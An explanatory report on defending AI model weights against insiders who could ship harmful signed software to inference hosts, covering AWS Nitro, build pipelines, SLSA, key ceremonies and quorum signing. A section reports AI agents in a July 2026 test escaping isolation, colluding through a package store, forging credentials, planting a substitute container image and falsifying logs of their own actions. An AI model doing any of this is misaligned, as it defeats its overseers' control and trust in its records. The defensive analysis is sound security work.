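# Signed host software and the build pipeline as a route to AI model weights

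## Why signing rights amount to access

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Developers encrypt the weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, so they are readable in the memory of every machine that answers users' requests. An inference host is such a machine together with its accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic.

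Some inference hosts have no way for employees to log in, which removes the most direct way for an insider to copy the weights. An insider here can be an employee, a contractor or an AI agent with legitimate access, or an outsider who has stolen such access. But people still write, build and update the software on these hosts, and a host accepts a new version if it carries a valid digital signature. An insider who can get harmful software signed and shipped doesn't need to log in, because the software runs where the weights are.

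As an illustration, a hypothetical developer might serve one model, with 1 TB of weights, from 5,000 inference hosts. Each host holds a full copy of the weights, so a thief needs access to only one. All the hosts run the same host image, which is the complete set of software that a host boots and runs. Anyone who can change that image can therefore reach all 5,000 copies.

### From power-on to the first answer

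When an inference host powers on, its processor first runs firmware, which is software stored on chips on the circuit board. The firmware prepares the memory and devices, then starts the boot loader, a small program that finds and starts the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It divides memory and processor time among programs and controls the devices. It starts background services, such as networking and logging, and then the serving software, which loads the weights and computes the model's answers. Before the host can answer its first request, the serving software must obtain a decryption key, read the encrypted weights from storage, decrypt them and place them in the memory of the host and its accelerators. Cloud servers usually also have a hypervisor, which runs beneath the kernel and divides one physical machine into several virtual machines.

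Any privileged layer in this chain can read the weights. Computers keep programs apart using tables that translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, and a program cannot read a location that its tables leave out. The kernel writes those tables, so it can give itself access to any location. A conventional hypervisor has the same power over the virtual machines above it. Firmware runs before either of them and can alter what it loads, and some firmware stays active afterwards where the kernel cannot observe it. The serving software needs no special privilege, since the weights are in its own memory.

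Memory encryption only partly protects the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, says it encrypts the memory of its rented machines on recent processors and uses a separate key for each machine with an AMD feature called SEV-SNP. This protects the weights from someone who probes the memory chips, and SEV-SNP can also keep out the hypervisor. But the processor decrypts the data whenever permitted software reads it, so the kernel and the serving software inside the virtual machine can still read the plain weights.

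### Hashes, signatures and checked start-up

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can identify a file's exact contents.

A digital signature connects a hash to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. From the file's hash H(file) and the private key, the signer computes a signature:

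signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

Anyone with the public key can check that a signature matches a file, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes. Code signing applies this method to software.

In secure boot, the hardware contains a public key, or the hash of one, that later software cannot change. Each stage of start-up verifies the signature on the next stage before running it, and a failed check stops the process. If an insider without access to the signing key alters the kernel file on a host, that host will not start.

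Measured boot keeps a record instead. Before each stage hands over control, it computes the hash of the next stage and sends it to protected hardware, commonly a chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's register. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with the new hash h:

new value = H(old value ‖ h)

The symbol ‖ joins the two values end to end. The final value depends on every hash and on their order, so a harmful stage cannot erase the entry that the previous stage made about it. In remote attestation, another machine requests a signed report of the register from the hardware and compares it with the value it expects. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a version in which customers build a machine image and work out its reference measurements in advance. Measured boot lets another system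 refuse to deal with a host that started the wrong software, but it does not stop that software from running.

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing and that some person or system able to use the private key approved it. It does not show that the software is harmless, that it matches the source code reviewers read, or who requested the signature and why. An old release with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so a host will accept it unless a separate rule sets a minimum version. Measured boot also relies on approval, because the expected value is the hash of an approved image, so the measurements of a harmful image on the approved list will match.

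### A host without a login: the AWS Nitro System

AWS has published an unusually full description of a system built on these ideas, the Nitro System. Launched in 2017, it underlies the company's rented virtual machines, called EC2 instances. Other companies, including Apple with Private Cloud Compute, have also built servers without operator logins, but Nitro is older and has had outside review. According to AWSInsider (2024), one of AWS's goals for AI is to make the infrastructure operator unable to access customers' AI data, including model weights.

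AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how a Nitro server starts. Each server has a main board, where the customer's software runs, and one or more separate computers called Nitro Cards, which handle networking, storage and management. The main card, the Nitro Controller, starts from code fixed in its chip at manufacture, then measures and verifies its early firmware. If the measurements are right, keys locked in a TPM decrypt the data needed for the next steps. If anything has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has checked the main board's firmware. Finally, the Controller loads a signed copy of the hypervisor, which has no shell (a program for typing commands) and no network software.

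AWS states that no system or person can log in to a Nitro host or read an instance's memory. Staff who maintain a server must use a limited set of authenticated and logged administrative commands, none of which can reach customer data. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, engineers cannot examine a subtle fault on the production machine and must reproduce it with the customer's help on separate debugging hardware.

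These restrictions apply to AWS's staff. A developer that rents Nitro machines still chooses the kernel and serving software inside its instances, so the developer's own engineers can ship a harmful version there without changing anything AWS has signed. AWS offers tools for that problem, including the attestation described above and Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments within an instance. These add protection against the developer's own engineers, but the developer must still trust AWS. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, advises users to account for AWS in their threat models as "a centralized point of trust".

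### Where the power has moved

The missing shell, the short list of commands and the refusal to expose memory are all features of signed software or firmware, so a later signed version could lack them. An attacker would not have to wait for a restart, because AWS can replace the entire running hypervisor while customers' instances keep running. This is usually good for security, since fixes arrive quickly and without scheduled downtime. But it also allows new privileged code to be installed beneath an instance that already has decrypted weights in memory, and a record made only at start-up would not describe that code.

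Security therefore depends mostly on the process that produces signed updates. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, a change begins with design documents and code review. At least one other team member or stakeholder reviews it, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from the Change Management Bar Raisers programme. Significant changes also get a security review from a separate AWS security team and from EC2 engineers, though AWS does not say who decides which changes are significant. An engineer acting alone would have to get a harmful change past at least two other people. That is a real obstacle, but it depends on the reviewers noticing what is wrong.

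A central build service then runs automated tests, which engineers cannot bypass. The tests look for faults and known kinds of security problem. AWS has not published enough detail to judge how much they would help against code that behaves correctly in every test but does something extra in production.

The automated pipeline then signs the software. The private key is accessible only through this pipeline, which logs every use, so no engineer can build a hypervisor independently and sign it by hand. But the pipeline signs anything that reaches the signing step with the right approvals, and people maintain the pipeline. Those who can change the review rules, build tools, tests or signing conditions have nearly as much power as if they held the key, even if they never see it. AWS's description covers changes to Nitro's code and configuration, but does not spell out how the company protects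 the pipeline from its own maintainers.

A dedicated system then sends the signed software to one group of data centres after another, and returns to the earlier version if it detects anomalous behaviour. This limits the damage from a faulty release very well, but it protects less against theft. Suppose the invented developer sends each new image to 1 percent of its hosts first, which is 50 machines on the illustrative figures, each holding the complete weights. The monitoring may not detect an image that copies the weights while answering requests normally, and a rollback the next day does not recover the copy.

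### What NCC Group examined

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consulting firm, to review the design in late 2022, and the results appeared in 2023. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven claims under review. Four concern what employees and administrative commands can reach: no employee can log in to a host, no administrative command can access customer content on it, and employees can read neither encrypted storage nor encrypted network traffic. Two more state that administrative access always requires authentication and authorisation, and always leaves a log entry. The last, which matters most here, is that hosts run only tested and signed software delivered by an authorised deployment service, and that no employee can put code on a host directly.

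Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, found that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. They went further than AWS's wording on the last claim and judged that the development and approval procedures would stop a malicious person from inserting unauthorised functions, even one with the access of an AWS operator or a Nitro developer. They do not say how many people would have to cooperate to defeat those procedures.

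The reviewers based their findings on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, internal documents and screen-sharing sessions. They did not test the system hands-on or examine the implementation of its components in depth. They excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and physical security, and state that they cannot attest that the implementation matches the design. A review of this kind can find a login that the design allows for or an administrative command that can do too much, but it cannot find a harmful line of code in a release.

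Reviewers Redford and Kuan give no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or is compelled to make them. A malicious update would be such a change. The reviewers also note that AWS designed the system so that abuse would have about the same impact as a small hardware failure. Limiting the number of machines affected is sensible for outages, but it does little to protect the invented developer, because one compromised host already exposes the whole model.

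NCC Group's later work for AWS has similar limits. Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, assessed a service that manages customers' clusters of machines. They confirmed AWS's claim that the service's control machines run only tested software from a trusted pipeline. Their scope excluded a detailed architecture review of the build and deployment process, the accounts that automated systems use, and who holds the credentials for those accounts. The claim that the pipeline is trusted therefore rests largely on AWS's own description of it.

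### The Nitro Isolation Engine

In June 2026 AWS released a hypervisor change that reduces the amount of signed code that can read a customer's memory. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the change. The Nitro Hypervisor used to enforce the separation between virtual machines itself, alongside device drivers and business logic. On the new machines a much smaller component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, does this alone. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a virtual machine, and the engine checks each request.

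Because the engine is small, AWS could use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The model and proof come to 330,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checks every step of the proof. They establish that the code meets its specification and has no memory errors or run-time failures. The engineers also proved a confidentiality property called noninterference. If two states of the machine differ only in secret data, an observer cannot tell them apart, and noninterference requires that this remain true after any step. A program that sets a public value to 1 only when a secret value is 1 breaks this rule, because the observer could work out the secret from the public value.

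According to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof so far covers only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly. The engine is available on instances with AWS's general-purpose Graviton5 processor, so a host that pairs AI accelerators with another processor does not benefit yet.

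The engine makes a harmful hypervisor much less useful to an insider with influence over signing, but the insider could still target the engine itself or the software inside the virtual machine. The proof applies to a particular version of the engine's code, and a signature on a different version would be just as valid unless the pipeline refuses to sign without a fresh proof. AWS intends to maintain the proofs as it adds features, and plans to let third parties inspect both the proofs and the source code. Inside the virtual machine, the developer's own kernel and serving software are supposed to read the weights, and a proof of isolation between machines doesn't cover what that software does with them.

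### SLSA, a common scale for source and builds

Since a signature does not show where a file came from, the industry has developed ways to record a file's origin. The best known is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), an open specification that grades how well an organisation protects its source code and builds. Google proposed it publicly in 2021, drawing on internal practice, in particular Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks jobs before they run in Google's data centres. Versions 1.0 (2023) and 1.1 graded only builds. Version 1.2 added a Source track alongside the Build track, each with its own levels.

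The division reflects two ways software can go wrong. Source integrity means that an accepted change reflects what the producer intended, went through the expected process and was not altered afterwards. Build integrity means that the finished package comes only from that source. SLSA gives a real example of each failure. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with access to the code added a change that redirected funds to themselves, which a second reviewer might have caught. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers broke into the build platform and inserted harmful code during each build. Source review could not have found that code, and customers received the updates with SolarWinds' valid signature.

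SLSA does not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, though it can reduce the risk from insiders in an otherwise trusted organisation. It recommends provenance, a signed record for each file of the source, build steps and builder that produced it, rather than inferring that running software is sound because a company's permissions make the official pipeline the only path to production. It describes such permission settings as "almost impossible to get right and keep right". AWS's published account of Nitro's change management describes a well-guarded path to production but mentions no provenance record that a customer could check for a particular hypervisor release.

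## Listing what and who can change a host

A developer cannot control changes to its hosts until it knows which parts can change and who can change them, so it starts with an inventory. The invented developer rents its 5,000 inference hosts from one cloud provider, and all its figures are illustrative. Its 1 TB of weights is realistic, since RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, assumed that the most capable models need terabytes of storage. Each host has eight accelerators with 192 GB of memory apiece, or 1,536 GB in all. The serving software spreads the weights evenly, so each accelerator holds 125 GB of weights and has room left for users' requests.

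The cloud provider supplies the machines, most of their firmware and the hypervisor. The developer assembles everything from the boot loader up. The developer, the cloud provider and several hardware makers each sign different parts of the host image, so no single signature covers all of it. The table shows the usual arrangement for rented hosts of this kind.

| Part of the host | Who writes it | Who signs it and holds the key |
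|---|---|---|
| CPU microcode | Processor maker | Processor maker |
| System firmware and board management controller firmware | Server maker or cloud provider | Server maker or cloud provider |
| Network card firmware | Card maker, or a cloud provider that designs its own cards | The same company |
| Accelerator firmware | Accelerator maker | Accelerator maker |
| Hypervisor | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
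| Boot loader | Open-source projects and Linux distributors | Distributor (with Microsoft signing a first stage) or developer |
| Kernel | Open-source contributors and Linux distributors | Distributor or developer |
| Drivers | Hardware makers and open-source contributors | Distributor or developer |
| Container images | Developer, on top of public base images | Developer, if anyone |
| Serving software | Developer and open-source projects | Developer, usually as part of a container image |
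| Accelerator kernels | Developer and accelerator maker | Usually nobody separately |
| Configuration | Developer's engineers | Often nobody |

### Parts that other companies sign

CPU microcode is instructions inside the processor that define how it carries out some of its more complex operations. The processor checks the maker's signature on each update. Updates disappear when the power goes off, so the system firmware or the kernel loads them again at every start. Whoever controls that step can choose among the versions the maker has signed, including one with a known flaw, but cannot create a new version.

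The board management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the main board that data-centre staff use to switch the server on and off, read its sensors and replace its firmware remotely, even while the main processors are off. On some servers it can also reach the main memory, so harmful BMC firmware could read the weights without involving the kernel. On Nitro servers, AWS places its security chip between the BMC and the main processors, where it can block traffic between them. The chip also stops the main processors from rewriting the board's firmware. This matters most when a customer rents a bare machine, which has no hypervisor to prevent such rewriting.

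Network cards read and write the host's memory directly. The kernel or hypervisor can confine a card to certain regions of memory, but the card still handles everything that passes through it. AWS keeps the keys for its storage and network encryption only in the memory of its Nitro Cards, where its operators and customers' software can't reach them. The card firmware therefore handles the data unencrypted. If the invented developer relied on that encryption alone, the firmware could read the weights on their way from storage. If the serving software decrypted the weights with a separate key, they would still be encrypted when they passed through the cards.

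AWS writes and signs the card firmware and can update each card, like the hypervisor, while the server is running. The developer therefore needs to know, for each part, who can trigger an update and whether the update requires a restart.

Accelerator firmware is signed by its maker, runs on small control processors inside each accelerator, and helps manage the memory that holds the weights. On recent NVIDIA chips, some of this firmware comes in the driver package and the driver loads it at startup, so a developer that updates the driver also changes the firmware. A harmful version on one accelerator would reach 125 GB of the illustrative weights, but all eight accelerators in a host normally run the same version.

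The developer can read little of this code, and its review rules do not apply to the companies that write it. It can record versions, delay updates it does not need and ask suppliers how they protect their keys. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for Security Level 5, RAND's highest. They call for an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, with continuous assessment against a security baseline. They also advise developers to approach accelerator makers while a chip is still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop.

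### Parts that the developer assembles

Control over the boot loader depends on which keys the firmware accepts. Many servers arrive with Microsoft's keys installed. Microsoft signs a small first-stage loader for the main Linux distributors, and that loader then checks the distributor's own boot loader and kernel. With these default keys, a host would start either the developer's image or a standard Linux system with a login prompt. The developer's signing process protects the host only if the developer removes the other keys or adds another check on what started.

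Drivers need as much scrutiny as the kernel, because most of them run with its full privileges. The Linux kernel can block drivers that lack an accepted signature. NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the kernel, so a developer can read that part, compile it and sign the result. Most of the libraries that accompany the driver come as compiled machine code.

Above the kernel, developers usually deliver programs as container images, which package a program with the libraries and files it needs. An image often starts from a public base image that people outside the company maintain, and the serving software inside it typically uses dozens of open-source libraries. The developer's signature covers all of this code, although its employees wrote only some of it.

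Accelerator kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the accelerators, such as multiplying matrices. They are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. They read the weights directly. Serving software often compiles some of them on the host just before use, so their final machine code does not yet exist when the developer signs the image. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only signed code on accelerators that hold protected weights, which is much stricter than common practice.

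The easiest way to shorten the inventory is to remove software from the host. AWS left general-purpose file systems and device drivers out of its hypervisor, so nobody has to review or sign updates to them. Thiergart and colleagues likewise want machines with access to weights to contain only the software they need, and to run only software that has been tested and signed. This approach suits an inference host better than an engineer's workstation because an inference host does a narrow job.

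### Why settings and scripts count as code

A script is a text file that a program called an interpreter reads and runs. Much serving software is partly written as Python scripts. If a host checks signatures only on compiled programs, an insider can change a script and the host will still run it, because the interpreter's own signature is valid. To prevent this, the signature on an image must cover every file in it, or the host must check each script before the interpreter opens it.

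Configuration changes can have the same effect while leaving the hashes of all the programs unchanged. A start-up option can make the kernel accept unsigned drivers. A debug setting can make a program save its whole memory to a file when it crashes, and on an inference host that file could contain weights. Another setting might specify the server that receives the host's logs, or a library to load before the main program.

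Some settings can restore the ability to log in to a host. For example, AWS lets customers connect to an instance's serial console, a text connection for repairing a machine that will not start properly. The hypothetical developer would have to make sure that no setting opened a login prompt there.

Files that look like data can also contain code. Python's pickle format, long used to store weights, can run commands when a program loads the file. Templates that arrange users' messages for the model can also run code, since some template languages can call functions.

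A practical rule is that an item needs the same review, signature and record as source code if changing it could change which code runs, which checks apply or where data goes. The objection is that this would slow down engineers, who often fix an outage by changing a setting within minutes. A developer can meet most of the need for quick changes by signing a list of permitted values in advance. Operators could then change how many requests a host handles at once, for example, but could not enter a new address for its logs.

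### Eight insider positions

Listing the parts and people involved shows where a harmful change could be made and who could make it. Job titles are a poor guide to who could make such a change, because one person may hold several kinds of access and an administrator may rarely use the most dangerous kind. Eight positions cover the main routes.

- An author writes changes to source code, build instructions or configuration and submits them for approval.
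- A reviewer approves other people's changes, and can let a harmful one through by agreement or by carelessness.
- A repository administrator runs the system that stores the source code, and can often change its review rules or grant exceptions to them.
- A build-platform administrator maintains the machines that turn source code into finished software, and may be able to alter the result without changing the source.
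- A key custodian holds a signing key or helps to unlock one, and may be able to sign a file that never went through the build process.
- A deployment-policy owner decides which signed images the hosts may run, and could readmit an old image with a known flaw.
- A vendor employee works for the cloud provider or a hardware or software supplier, and may be able to influence what that company signs.
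- An AI agent with permission to commit code has an author's access, and sometimes a reviewer's access or the right to start builds as well.

Maintainers of open-source libraries resemble vendor employees, except that the developer usually has no contract with them and may not know who they are.

Suppose the developer has 300 authors, five repository administrators and four build-platform administrators. Each author needs a reviewer's approval, but without further controls, any of the nine administrators might be able to change an image alone. A file signed by a custodian does nothing until someone delivers it to a host. The inventory should therefore record, for each part, the smallest group of people who could change it on a running host.

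The AI agent has its own entry because the usual deterrents to insiders, such as background checks and prosecution, do not apply to it. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of this threat, and they leave AI-specific measures to later versions of their standard.

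### What human insiders have taken

Public cases show that insiders steal from AI companies, but none of those below involved stealing weights through a signed host image. The best documented case is Linwei Ding's, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential AI documents to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* gives the prosecutors' wider count of more than 1,000 files and roughly 14,000 pages, and adds that Ding disguised the copying to avoid security systems.

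The documents described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not list model weights among their contents.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, according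 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Still, the uploads continued for about eleven months. The case is good evidence that a trusted engineer at a leading AI company may steal, but weaker evidence about the theft of weights. RAND points out that design information is small and many employees need it, whereas few tasks require free access to a full copy of the weights. Fourteen thousand pages would also take up a tiny fraction of 1 TB.

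Weights have leaked by other routes. RAND counts one clear, irreversible leak of a leading model and perhaps a second. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Meta had already given its weights to outside researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers, so neither leak required compromising an inference host. The SolarWinds attack is the clearer precedent for an attack through signed software, although it did not target model weights.

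### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, which use tools and act over many steps, and ran on isolated virtual computers with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped that isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed them to do so.

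METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the days around the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal its answers. In two-party review of AI-written code, a company could therefore be badly wrong to count approvals from AI agents as if they came from independent people.

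The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A log that an agent can edit is therefore weak evidence of what the agent did. These figures are approximate, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. Their work did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

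OpenAI says in its technical report that, starting on 9 July, an agent placed a substitute container image in an internal store under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the substitute and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Of these events, this one is closest to the route through the host image, because the agent tried to get its code run by tampering with the software supply. But the image belonged to a security test, and the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, not to steal weights.

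On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a group of research machines and obtained credentials for other services, including one that automates builds. OpenAI's list of what they reached on its infrastructure does not include model weights, and the company says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. At Hugging Face, agents had already altered a private source repository and submitted a draft change. The draft never became part of the product, but the automated build system ran the agents' code anyway. Requiring approval to accept a change does not protect a build system that runs the change before approval. Data can also act as code, as when agents got Hugging Face's servers to run commands hidden in a dataset's metadata.

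The agents' conduct may be relevant to agents that do ordinary engineering, even though OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software. OpenAI traces an early attempt to compromise the package store to an agent in training that was trying to complete a spreadsheet and could not open the files it needed. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told reporters that cheating outside security tasks was more concerning, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). OpenAI says its production guardrails would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. An agent that writes serving software would need similar guardrails, even if it worked only inside the company.

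On 13 July the agents also stole the key that the package store used to sign administrator credentials, and used it to forge credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found a copy of the key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to become administrators again. The key signed credentials, not software, but the agents could copy it because programs on the server could read it. An insider could copy a code-signing key just as easily if the developer stored it the same way.

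## Keeping signing keys out of one person's hands

To stop people or programs from copying a signing key, organizations usually keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. A program sends the HSM a hash and receives a signature. An intruder on a server connected to the HSM may be able to request signatures but cannot copy the key.

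Stealing a key and misusing a signing service are different attacks. A thief with a copy of the key can sign any file on any computer for as long as hosts trust that key, and the owner has no record of it. Someone who misuses the service has to submit each file to it, should leave a log entry each time, and can't sign anything more once their access ends. But the signature is equally valid in both cases, and one harmful image is enough for an attack. In the SolarWinds attack, the company itself signed the attackers' code, so they didn't need its key.

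Certificate authorities (CAs) face the same problem. These companies sign certificates, which state that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. Antipov (2026) reports in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* that attackers got into a system at DigiCert, a large CA, through a screenshot in a support request. They obtained 75 signatures that helped malware get past Windows' defences. Such an attack can succeed even if the CA's own keys never leave their HSMs.

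### Keys that leave the HSM

A hardware security module (HSM) protects a key only while the key is inside it. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports that browser makers had to block eight compromised keys in October 2026. The keys belonged to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority (CA). The Chrome team found no rogue certificates in the public certificate logs. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) describes an urgent update that the Go programming language team released on 20 October to make programs refuse the eight keys.

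In November eMudhra revoked eight more certificate authorities that it had declared unaffected by a key compromise, after finding that its own Python script had exposed private keys in a program's memory during a hardware security module (HSM) transfer, according to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026). A developer can avoid this by generating each key inside an HSM and letting it leave only in encrypted form, for another HSM to decrypt. Importing an existing key from a server is much weaker, because nobody can prove that no other copy remains.

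### The DNS root key ceremony

The most openly documented example of careful key custody is the root key of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses. This single key is at the top of the chain of signatures that protects DNS records. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for managing it. IANA is the set of internet coordination functions run by an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN.

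Staff create the key at a planned ceremony in a secure facility, with members of the internet community as witnesses. The HSMs never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to a witness's account in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Two staff members open two safes, one containing the HSMs and the other the credentials that activate them, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. Three of seven "crypto officers" then insert smartcards one at a time, and three must stay while the HSM is active. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

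After the HSM has generated the key, staff make encrypted backups for every facility and seal them in signed, tamper-evident bags. If anyone loses track of a bag in transit, the key counts as compromised and never enters service. All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes. Security depends on who holds the cards and who is watching. Because the PIN is public, an officer cannot lock everyone out by forgetting it.

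The master key that encrypts the backups has a higher threshold. An HSM splits it into seven shares, and restoring it takes five. This makes sense because three officers can use the root key only in a guarded room, whereas someone with the master key and a stolen backup could recover the root key elsewhere. IANA checks every year that each holder still has their share.

The invented developer could create the root key for its host images in much the same way, with an outside auditor and someone from the cloud provider among the witnesses. This would make it very hard for a key custodian to keep a private copy, but it would not stop a build-platform administrator from changing an image before anyone signs it. A ceremony is too slow for signing several images a week, so the root key should sign only other keys, and those keys should sign the images.

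### Splitting a key or splitting the decision

A quorum is the minimum number of people who must act together, written as k out of n. Thiergart and colleagues ask for at least two people to authorise any critical operation involving protected models. A developer can enforce a quorum on a signing key in several ways, which differ in where the complete key exists and who could bypass the quorum.

Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a stored key. To share a secret s among five people so that any three can recover it, a computer picks two random numbers, a and b, and computes:

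f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod a prime number)

The first custodian receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work out f(0), which is s. With s = 42, a = 7, b = 3 and the prime 101, the first three shares are 52, 68 and 90. The custodians holding them recover s by computing 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 156 − 204 + 90 = 42. Two custodians learn nothing about s from their shares, because some curve passes through their two points for every possible value of s.

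However, the custodians must combine their shares on one machine to use the key, and whoever controls that machine can copy the whole key. Shamir sharing therefore suits a rarely used backup better than a key that signs every week.

With threshold signatures, the custodians never reassemble the key. Each one uses a share to compute a partial signature, and a computer combines these into an ordinary signature that hosts check with one public key. The widely used RSA method gives the simplest example. An RSA signature on a hash h is h^d mod N, where d is the private key and N is a public number. If three custodians hold numbers d₁, d₂ and d₃ that add up to d, they can sign separately and multiply the results:

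h^d₁ × h^d₂ × h^d₃ = h^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = h^d (mod N)

This version needs all three custodians. Schemes that need only k of n custodians combine the same idea with Shamir's secret sharing. If the custodians also create their shares jointly, no machine ever holds the private exponent d. The drawback is more complicated software, with more room for mistakes. Custodians also need a trustworthy way to see which file a hash belongs to. Otherwise, requiring three approvals protects no better against signing a harmful image than requiring one.

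An approval workflow keeps the whole key in one HSM and requires several people to approve each signing request before a service passes it to the HSM. This is the easiest arrangement to fit into an automated pipeline, and AWS's pipeline-only signing key for Nitro is similar. But the workflow's protection depends on the security of the software that counts the approvals. If that software holds the HSM's credentials, its administrator may be able to request a signature without any approvals. Some HSMs can prevent this by checking the approvers' signatures before signing, but anyone who can change the HSM's settings may still be able to bypass the check.

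For frequent releases, an HSM that checks approvals itself is probably the best choice for most developers, with Shamir shares protecting its backup. Threshold signatures are worth the extra complexity for a developer who does not want to trust any single HSM, its maker or its operator.

### What a quorum is worth

Suppose each of n custodians has the same probability p of being compromised over a year, by an outsider or by their own choice, and that these events are independent. The probability that an attacker gets at least k of them is:

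P = Σ (i = k to n) C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For three of five custodians and p = 1 percent, the terms are:

- exactly three compromised: 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² = 0.00000980
- exactly four compromised: 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 = 0.00000005
- all five compromised: 0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

The total is about 0.00000985, or roughly 1 in 100,000, against 1 in 100 for a single custodian.

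A quorum also makes it harder for the developer to sign when it needs to. Signing fails if at least n − k + 1 custodians are unavailable, so the same formula gives the probability of failure, with n − k + 1 in place of k and the probability that a custodian is unavailable in place of p. The table assumes each custodian is unavailable 10 percent of the time. All its figures are illustrative.

| Custodians needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough of them in a year | Chance that too few are available at a given moment |
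|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,020 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 101,500 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, since it improves on a single custodian in both columns. Requiring all five would block an urgent security fix about four times in ten. Permanently losing one share would also make the key unusable, unless the developer had a separate backup.

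The security figures greatly understate the risk if the custodians share a point of failure. If two of the five keep their credentials on one shared laptop, an attacker who compromises it needs only one more custodian. This raises the probability of a successful attack roughly 30 times, to about 1 in 3,400. If one administrator manages all five laptops and has even a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised, the probability is about 1 in 990. If one HSM operator can bypass the quorum and has the same 1 percent chance of being compromised as everyone else, the probability is back to about 1 in 100.

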